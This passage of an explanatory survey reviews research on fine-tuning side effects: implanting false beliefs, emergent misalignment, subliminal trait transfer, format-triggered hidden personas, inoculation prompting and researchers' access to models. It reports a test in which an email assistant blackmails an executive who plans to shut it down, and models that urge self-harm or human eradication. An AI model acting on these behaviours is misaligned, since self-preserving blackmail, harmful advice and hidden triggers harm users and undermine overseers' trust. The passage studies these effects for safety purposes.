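Developers usually make a chatbot by pre-training a base model on a large body of text, then post-training it to be an assistant. Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF harms models by interfering with post-training. Adding the documents before post-training is cleaner, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did in *Model Spec Midtraining* with documents about the values a model should have. But developers must then repeat post-training to test each change to the documents.

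Grafting avoids the repetition. The researchers apply SDF to the base model, record the change in its weights, Δ, and add the same change to the finished model:

grafted weights = θ(finished) + Δ = θ(base) + Δ + [θ(finished) − θ(base)]

Suppose post-training raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, while SDF on the base model lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9. Then Δ is −0.1 and the grafted weight is 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The method assumes that the two changes still work when added together.

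The assumption held better in some tests than in others. With five false factual claims, grafting avoided 73% of the reality drift on made-up things and 85% of the loss in firmness of preferences, but it implanted the claims a little less strongly (82 against 93). In Llama 3.3 70B it preserved most of the separation, but the trained behaviours scored only 42.5, against 74.6 under ordinary SDF. In a single run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights), grafting avoided 37% of the drift. Outsiders can use grafting only where the developer has released both the base model and the finished one.

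### One model for any claim in its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. In 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains a model on documents about many false claims. Each document follows a system prompt that states its claim inside a special tag, and the training loss covers only the document, not the prompt. The model should thus learn to treat whatever is in the tag as established knowledge, including claims it has never seen.

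Training on these documents alone made the model unreliable when the tag was absent. The researchers therefore added documents with true claims in the tag. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim, and trained the model on the answers it had previously given to them.

The belief rate here is how often Qwen3-8B acted on an unseen claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt in its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions, it was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

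The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably inflated the result. For claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims in about 90% of cases, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20%. Most of its apparent belief was therefore a matter of following the tag.

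Prompt-conditioned SDF reduced the separation between real and invented things less than ordinary SDF did. On the scale from 0 to 1, the separation was 0.94 in the original Qwen3-8B, 0.84 after prompt-conditioned SDF, and an average of 0.62 in 25 models each trained on one claim.

### Push-back, and training against the measure

The implanted beliefs were weaker when a user objected. Sutradhar and Roger had the user question each claim and then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. After both objections, the original model still asserted the claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. Models trained on a single claim resisted the objections better, especially for egregious claims and for events after the training data ended.

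The researchers added reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. They rewarded the model only if it acted on the claim and never named the tag or the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. It also raised the share of claims that survived both objections to 55%.

They warn that the reward trains directly against their main measure, so a model could learn to avoid mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. The measure can also be misleading in other ways. In one failed run at a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0.

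As a partly independent check, they translated middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest at each position. Just after the tag, false claims produced an average of 0.53 such words in the original model and 0.01 in the prompt-conditioned one. After reinforcement learning, but not before, claims that still triggered more of these words were less likely to survive the objections. The word count therefore adds some evidence of belief, but it can't establish whether the model believes an individual claim.

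The method was meant to help with safety tests, where a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Sutradhar and Roger tried it on a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They told Qwen3.6-27B that the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with this claim in the tag, 13 with it in the plain system prompt, 20 with it in the user's message, and 13 without it. The tag offered no clear advantage, and the trained model had rarely suspected a test in the first place.

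The training itself had a larger effect than any of these claims. Without an added claim, the original model used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs and the trained model in 33 of 240. An auditor who used the trained model to predict the original's behaviour would have greatly underestimated the risk.

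## Fine-tuning that changes more than was intended, from 2025

Many adjustments to a model's weights would fit the same fine-tuning examples, and some of them change the model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. Reality drift after SDF is one example. From 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about one narrow subject could change a model's apparent character, even when the examples didn't mention what changed.

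A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 in programming tasks and 0 elsewhere. The second is 2 whenever the model answers as an assistant. Training on harmful code has to raise the sum by 10 in programming tasks. The smallest change to the two weights that does this is +2 and +4, since 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. In a conversation about boredom, where only the second feature is active, the sum then rises by 8. Raising only the first weight, by 10, would have confined the change to programming, but that is a larger adjustment and fits the training examples no better.

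### Insecure code and its two controls

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment, in work that *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

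Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that when insecure code is requested for a class, a model can explain why it is insecure without assuming bad intent. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later trained GPT-4.1 on the second dataset and put the test questions in a similar teaching context. They found that 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

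### Rates by model

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The rate also depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in only one run.

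Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Their score for each behaviour is

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as 0.5. These are the averages:

| Model | Average shift |
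|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

These results show no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. The two findings do not strictly conflict, since Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion weights and used many kinds of data. The extremes of the table also need caution. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged.

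A single misalignment rate can also fail to show which associations changed. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions, but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A developer who relied on those questions alone would have missed a change in how the models treat social groups.

### A villain's persona, or nearness to the training data

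The two-feature calculation leaves open what the broad feature might be. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder:

1. They ran the model before and after harmful fine-tuning on the same test questions, and recorded the average activity of 2.1 million features.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had grown the most.
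3. They steered with each of these, looking for features that caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the fine-tuned one.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. In their explanation, a model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one because this makes bad code or bad advice more probable, which lowers the training error. The character's other behaviour then becomes more likely too. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same broad effect, and subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones.

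Later work supports parts of this account. OpenAI also found a feature for the helpful assistant that weakened in misaligned models, and its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring this feature by steering brought misalignment below 1%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar persona features in four open models. Steering with a single feature induced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) moved a misalignment persona direction into a model that shared only its pre-training with the source. This also produced broad misalignment, but in only 2.8% of answers. Whether fine-tuning used the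 direction at all depended on the training method.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured each test prompt's cosine distance from that average. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as program code, roughly halved the misalignment rate on average.

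Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that training on different datasets produced. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

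These results are evidence against a single "evil" direction that every dataset strengthens. They don't rule out persona features, since training could strengthen a persona mainly on prompts close to the training data. The correlation of −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so predictions for individual prompts would probably be worse.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

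Insecure code at least contains something an inspector could object to. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that training data can transmit a trait without any visible trace of it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats.
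2. Have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student", which is a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in a small Qwen model.

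They also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when the teacher has itself been trained. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount d. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

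step = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product with d shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

d · step = η |Jd|²

The dot product of the student's and teacher's movements is never negative, and is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ. Suppose each model outputs the sum of two weights, and the teacher has moved by (2, −1). The outputs differ by 1. With η = 0.5, the student moves by (0.5, 0.5), and its output then matches the teacher's. The student's first weight has moved in the same direction as the teacher's and its second in the opposite direction, but the dot product is 0.5, so the overall movement is partly towards the teacher.

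The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same model, because J and d have to describe the same network. If the student started with different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's would also reflect that difference, and closing the gap wouldn't necessarily reproduce the teacher's change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that a full training run transmits the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the effect in small image classifiers. The student receives only random noise as input and learns to copy extra outputs that weren't used in training the teacher on handwritten digits.

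Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes as evidence that the signal doesn't depend on meaning. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on training with LoRA. It grew and then shrank as they increased the number of weights that LoRA adds, and it vanished when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on using the same system prompt as in training. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but in 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original rate of 8.9%.

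*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no effect from training all weights in three open models. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) did find the effect in Google's Gemma 3 4B, though in most runs it disappeared as training continued. OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service trains models, so it isn't clear which of these findings apply to GPT-4.1.

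### Bird names, economics and other harmless data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported odd generalisations from data that was neither harmful nor generated by a biased teacher. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model took on a 19th-century persona on other subjects as well. Another dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer. The 90 examples shared a distinctive format. The resulting model normally behaved as ChatGPT, but when a question used that format, it sometimes gave its name as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

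Each of the 90 answers is innocuous by itself (many people like Wagner, for example), but the model had already learned in its original training to associate them all with one person.

Political associations can spread in a similar way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics, which passed OpenAI's checks on training data. On unrelated topics such as criminal justice, right-leaning answers moved the model to the right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left by 0.17. Fifty examples of diversity-focused workplace advice had nearly as large an effect. Training even changed how often the model chose physical directions such as "right" or "clockwise", from 47% of the time originally to 54% after right-leaning training and 42%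 after left-leaning training.

The size of the political shift depends on the test. On questions from an existing set of opinion surveys, which didn't require a model as judge, the score moved only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.07. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how far such shifts reach. The researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect of this training weakened as questions moved away from politics, but it still changed the models' behaviour on a task that measures gender bias. An association between occupations and gender can therefore shift without any training examples about either. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the models'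 attitude to those subjects but not their behaviour on practical tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than implanted facts do.

### What models learn about AI from text about AI

A chatbot's original training text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive AI. If a model associates "AI" with such behaviour, it may act that way when told that it is an AI. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on four mixtures of about 550 billion tokens. They trained the models from scratch instead of fine-tuning existing ones, so they could control nearly all the text about AI in the training data.

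They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The added documents covered the same scenarios as the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | First set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
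| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The benefit carried over to the held-out questions, but the harm from the added bad examples did not. All the models then received the same further training as assistants and a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest. After that, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text and 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the effect of bad examples is hard to predict even in this controlled setting.

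Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last 10% of training, so applying the approach to existing models takes relatively little compute. But choosing between two written options is a limited test and may not reflect what a larger model would do when it can take actions.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from adopting a trait of its training data more generally, by adding a prompt that requests the trait to the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. After they removed the prompt, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Because the prompt already made Spanish likely, training did little to change the model's language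 in general.

For insecure code, the prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, this lowered emergent misalignment on GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, and the models still learned to write insecure code. It also worked for a dataset of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had caused some misalignment without the prompt. A similar prompt that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour had no such effect. Wichers and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently under the same name, found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards.

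Prompts may still be able to bring the trait out, however. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Using that prompt again after training brought the persona back almost every time, and even the opposite instruction sometimes did. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produce activations close to those of the inoculated training examples, and that similarity in wording predicts this less well.

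### Diluting the data

Mixing in ordinary data has a comparable weakness. In the two-feature calculation, ordinary conversations would force the second weight back to zero, and the first would have to supply the whole increase of 10. The model would then be harmless in conversation and as harmful as before in programming tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They tested models with ordinary questions and with prompts that resembled the training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string:

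| Training | Unwanted answers, ordinary prompts | Unwanted answers, prompts like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler data with inoculation | 1% or less in most runs | near 100% |

The last row counts answers in which the model gave its name as Hitler, which happened 31% of the time without inoculation. Later training on ordinary chats left the least unwanted behavior. Wang and colleagues had also found that training on 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, but they did not test it with prompts of this kind. For political data, Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of generic examples. The left-leaning model kept about half of its political shift, while the right-leaning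 model lost most of its own.

Diluting unusual training examples with ordinary ones can even create a problem. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model told to answer only in German. Every request in the examples came from a user called Michael. The student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from an ordinary teacher for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Similarly, adding modern bird names to 600 archaic ones raised the share of 19th-century answers to Michael from 8% to 72%, although the model that judged these answers was lenient.

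Their explanation is that the original lists always combine the task with the name, so training attributes the German to the task, which is absent from ordinary chat. The added lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name. They express this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the trait that appears when Michael chats normally, p is the number of lists from the German teacher, and n is the number of added lists. q measures how similar the added data is, from 0 to 1, and a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500, p = 5,000 and q = 1, L rises from 0.03 without added lists to 0.76 with 100,000. The researchers chose a and c for illustration, so the close match with 72% doesn't confirm the formula. But the experiment shows that inspecting or testing a batch of data by itself can miss its effect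 in a mixture.

### Intervening while training runs

The simplest intervention is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their open models every five training steps and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping in time avoided it and kept at least 90% of the trained skill. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of its misalignment.

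Steering can also limit what fine-tuning changes. Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues, removes the direction of an unwanted concept from the activations throughout training, so the model can't reduce its error by strengthening that concept. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment fell about tenfold in two open models. The method needs white-box access, and someone must first find and interpret the right features for each model. It protects only against concepts that someone thought to remove.

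### Forecasting a side effect

Some side effects can be partly predicted before training. Li and colleagues' distance measure needs only the original model's activations, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used such activations to predict which questions would get misaligned answers. People without access to activations can preview the effects by putting a few training examples in the prompt. Graham and colleagues found that five examples usually revealed the direction of a political shift, though not its full size. The same method failed to reproduce the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, so a developer who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the training data was safe.

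Nobody can yet reliably predict which models a dataset will affect, or which untested associations will change. The results also depend partly on chance. Dubiński and colleagues trained several copies of GPT-4.1 on the same inoculated Hitler data, changing only the random seed. Given the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

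## Which methods outside researchers can use, 2019 to 2026

Prompting is the only method described so far that outside researchers can use on almost every model. The table shows what each method requires and who could meet those requirements in December 2026.

| Method | What it requires | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding analysis | The model's own vectors | Anyone who can run the model | The developer; customers can buy vectors only from separate embedding models |
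| Prompting | Inputs and outputs | Anyone | Any customer |
| Weight edits | Gradients, and the ability to overwrite weights | Anyone with the hardware | The developer |
| Steering | Reading and changing activations while the model runs | Anyone with the hardware, or with an account on a remote research service | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | Training on one's own examples | Anyone with the hardware, or with an account on a hosted training service | Customers, for some Google and Amazon models; OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers, until 6 January 2027 |

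A developer can also give chosen outsiders, such as auditors, access by private agreement. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a company's own teams usually have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and external researchers and civil-society groups have black-box access.

Fine-tuning is hard to place on this scale. Charnock and colleagues' scheme lists "unfiltered" fine-tuning as grey-box access, but OpenAI's public service offered less than that because OpenAI checked customers' training data. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists supervised training, reinforcement learning and custom training formulas as one entry under "system access", alongside sampling and model internals.

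### From downloads to rented models

In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages, and by the end of the year outside researchers could apply any method to the full model. GPT-3 followed in 2020 as a paid service without downloadable weights. Weight-editing research in 2022 therefore used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, although much stronger closed models already existed.

Public fine-tuning services later restored some of outside researchers' ability to modify closed models. In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 by uploading examples and starting a training job themselves. Thousands of organisations then trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI added fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024. The same year, Anthropic announced a fine-tuning preview for one small model in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*. The preview was available on request in one AWS region.

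These services gave outsiders their best way to study how closed models respond to training. The experiments with insecure code, archaic bird names and slanted answers about economics all used OpenAI's service. But customers could study only the outputs of the models they had trained.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is now withdrawing the service in three steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out:

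- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to start.
- On 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create new training jobs.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will lose it too.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with all models fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity will have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity after the shutdown, which it says may be possible in some cases.

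OpenAI had already narrowed the range of models that customers could fine-tune. In May 2026, one user reported in the customer discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants were available for supervised training and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October.

OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because demand is falling. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email telling developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is plausible for a company that wants its invoices in a fixed layout, but prompting doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what training does to a model, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The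 quoted email gives no safety reason, and one customer in the discussion guessed that the cause was a shortage of computing power.

Once GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer available, outside researchers who relied on OpenAI's service will also be unable to repeat published experiments on those models to check a result or test a new explanation of it.

In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft gave current customers of its cloud service slightly more time to train two versions of these models, with deployments running until 31 March 2027. The extension doesn't cover research groups that weren't already customers.

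### What Google, Amazon and Anthropic offer

Google still advertises fine-tuning for closed models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how to prepare a dataset and create a training job. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a third-party summary from June, lists four models that customers can train: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these is Google's strongest model in December 2026, and a model's appearance in the documentation doesn't guarantee that a given customer will get access to tune it.

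Amazon lets customers fine-tune some of its closed Nova models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed four Nova language models in June 2026, seven of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku.

AWS allows no new training jobs on a model once it has "Legacy" status. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku received that status on 10 March 2026 in the only region that offered the training, and was shut down there on 10 September. Sawers wrote in May that customers could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon, but by AWS's dates they could no longer start new jobs. AWS had described Bedrock as the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude, so the public now appears to have no way to train a Claude model.

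### Working with open weights

AWS also shut down four of the seven Llama models on its list on Bedrock in July 2026, and it moved the other three to Legacy status on 30 September. But anyone who has the weights can still run these models elsewhere, so an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B will remain repeatable for as long as someone keeps a copy of that model's weights.

The main obstacle for outside researchers is memory. A model's weights usually take 2 bytes each, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB just to load. Training every weight in the ordinary way takes about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the running averages that the training program keeps. Some researchers save memory by rounding each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte.

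| Number of weights | Running the model | Running it at 4 bits | Training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 16,000 GB |

These figures leave out activations, which take up additional memory. A common data-centre GPU has 80 GB, so the smallest model fits on one, the middle one needs two, and the largest needs 25 just to run. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces the 25 to seven but slightly changes the model's probabilities, which matters when a study measures those probabilities.

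The methods differ in how much of this they require. Steering with an average of contrasts needs little more than running the model. ROME also computes gradients, but only to find one vector. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory that training needs because it leaves the original weights fixed. Training 350 million added weights on a 70-billion-weight model takes about 5.6 GB, on top of the 140 GB for the original weights.

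People without the hardware can rent it by the job. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that trains open models such as Llama 3.1, either with LoRA or by changing all the weights. Microsoft has added Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS-20B, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.3 70B to its own service. These services are convenient for standard fine-tuning, but the provider decides which models and training procedures to support.

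Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives researchers more control over training. The researcher writes the training program on an ordinary computer and decides what data to use, what error to minimise and when to update the weights. Tinker runs the heavy calculations on its own GPUs, using LoRA, and the researcher can download the trained weights. Tinker suits experiments such as synthetic document fine-tuning or inoculation prompting. It is less useful for steering, which requires access to the activations.

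The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service at Northeastern University, fills that gap. A researcher who wants to steer a model too large for the local computer would proceed as follows:

1. Write a short program that names a layer and states what to do there, such as "save this activation" or "add this vector".
2. Send the program to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
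3. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's text and carries out the instructions when it reaches the layer.
4. NDIF sends back the saved activations and the model's output.

Many people share the same loaded model, so each user's changes last for only one request. Temporary changes are enough for steering, causal tracing and embedding analysis, but someone who wants to keep a weight edit still needs a copy of the model.

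In December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they would meet the definition of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. But the gap between the best closed models and those studied in earlier sections is much wider. Most experiments on weights and activations used models with 2 to 70 billion weights, and several used Llama 2, released in 2023. Few academic groups can afford to run the largest open models, let alone train them.

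### What a closed service still reveals

A customer of a closed model always gets its outputs. Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which makes it much cheaper to measure an association. Without them, a researcher has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability is p and the researcher takes n independent samples, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

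1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

A researcher needs about 900 samples to establish, to within 3 percentage points, that a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" 30% of the time. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would appear about once in 900 samples, if at all. A weight edit that raised the probability of "Rome" from 0.0001 to 0.001 would therefore be very hard to detect with that many samples, but easy to see in the model's own scores.

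Closed developers that sell embeddings generally produce them with a separate model built for search and classification. A WEAT score on those embeddings measures that model's associations, which may differ from the associations of the company's chatbot.

Terms of use limit which methods outside researchers may apply. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibited reverse engineering and restricted the use of outputs to develop competing models. Ordinary bias tests do not conflict with such terms. Inferring a model's internals from its outputs comes closer to violating them, as does training an open model on a closed model's answers to study the copy.

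OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program have also given successful applicants credit for the companies' services. This credit pays for the 900 samples, but it doesn't by itself provide activations or weights.

### Why developers hold back

Charnock and colleagues sort the obstacles to deeper access into two groups, security and staff capacity. They write about evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, but much of what they say also applies to other researchers.

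Even modest access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. This is possible because the model's last step multiplies an activation of d numbers by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, producing a score for each token. If d is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the lists of scores can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. Someone who collects enough of these lists can count the directions to learn d. An outsider with access to activations and gradients might also recover parts of the weights.

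The other security concern is misuse. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a developer that offers it has to monitor how customers use the fine-tuned models. When OpenAI made fine-tuning available for GPT-4o, Peng, Allard and Heidel wrote that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. This monitoring and testing takes staff time, as does any arrangement for giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack people with the right experience.

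They argue that developers can probably manage these risks. An interface can let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers, much as NDIF does for open models. Non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor does are routine in other industries. Some newer privacy technology is not yet efficient enough for very large models.

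The argument is more convincing for a few vetted evaluators than for the public, because a company can sign agreements with ten auditors and watch each of them closely, but not with thousands of anonymous customers. A university group that studies gender associations falls between the two. It poses little danger, but it may have more trouble negotiating access because it has less to offer the developer than an auditor whose report might reassure regulators.

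### Do findings on open models carry over?

Outside researchers can apply most methods only to open-weight models, but most people use closed models. The evidence on whether the results also hold for closed models varies by method.

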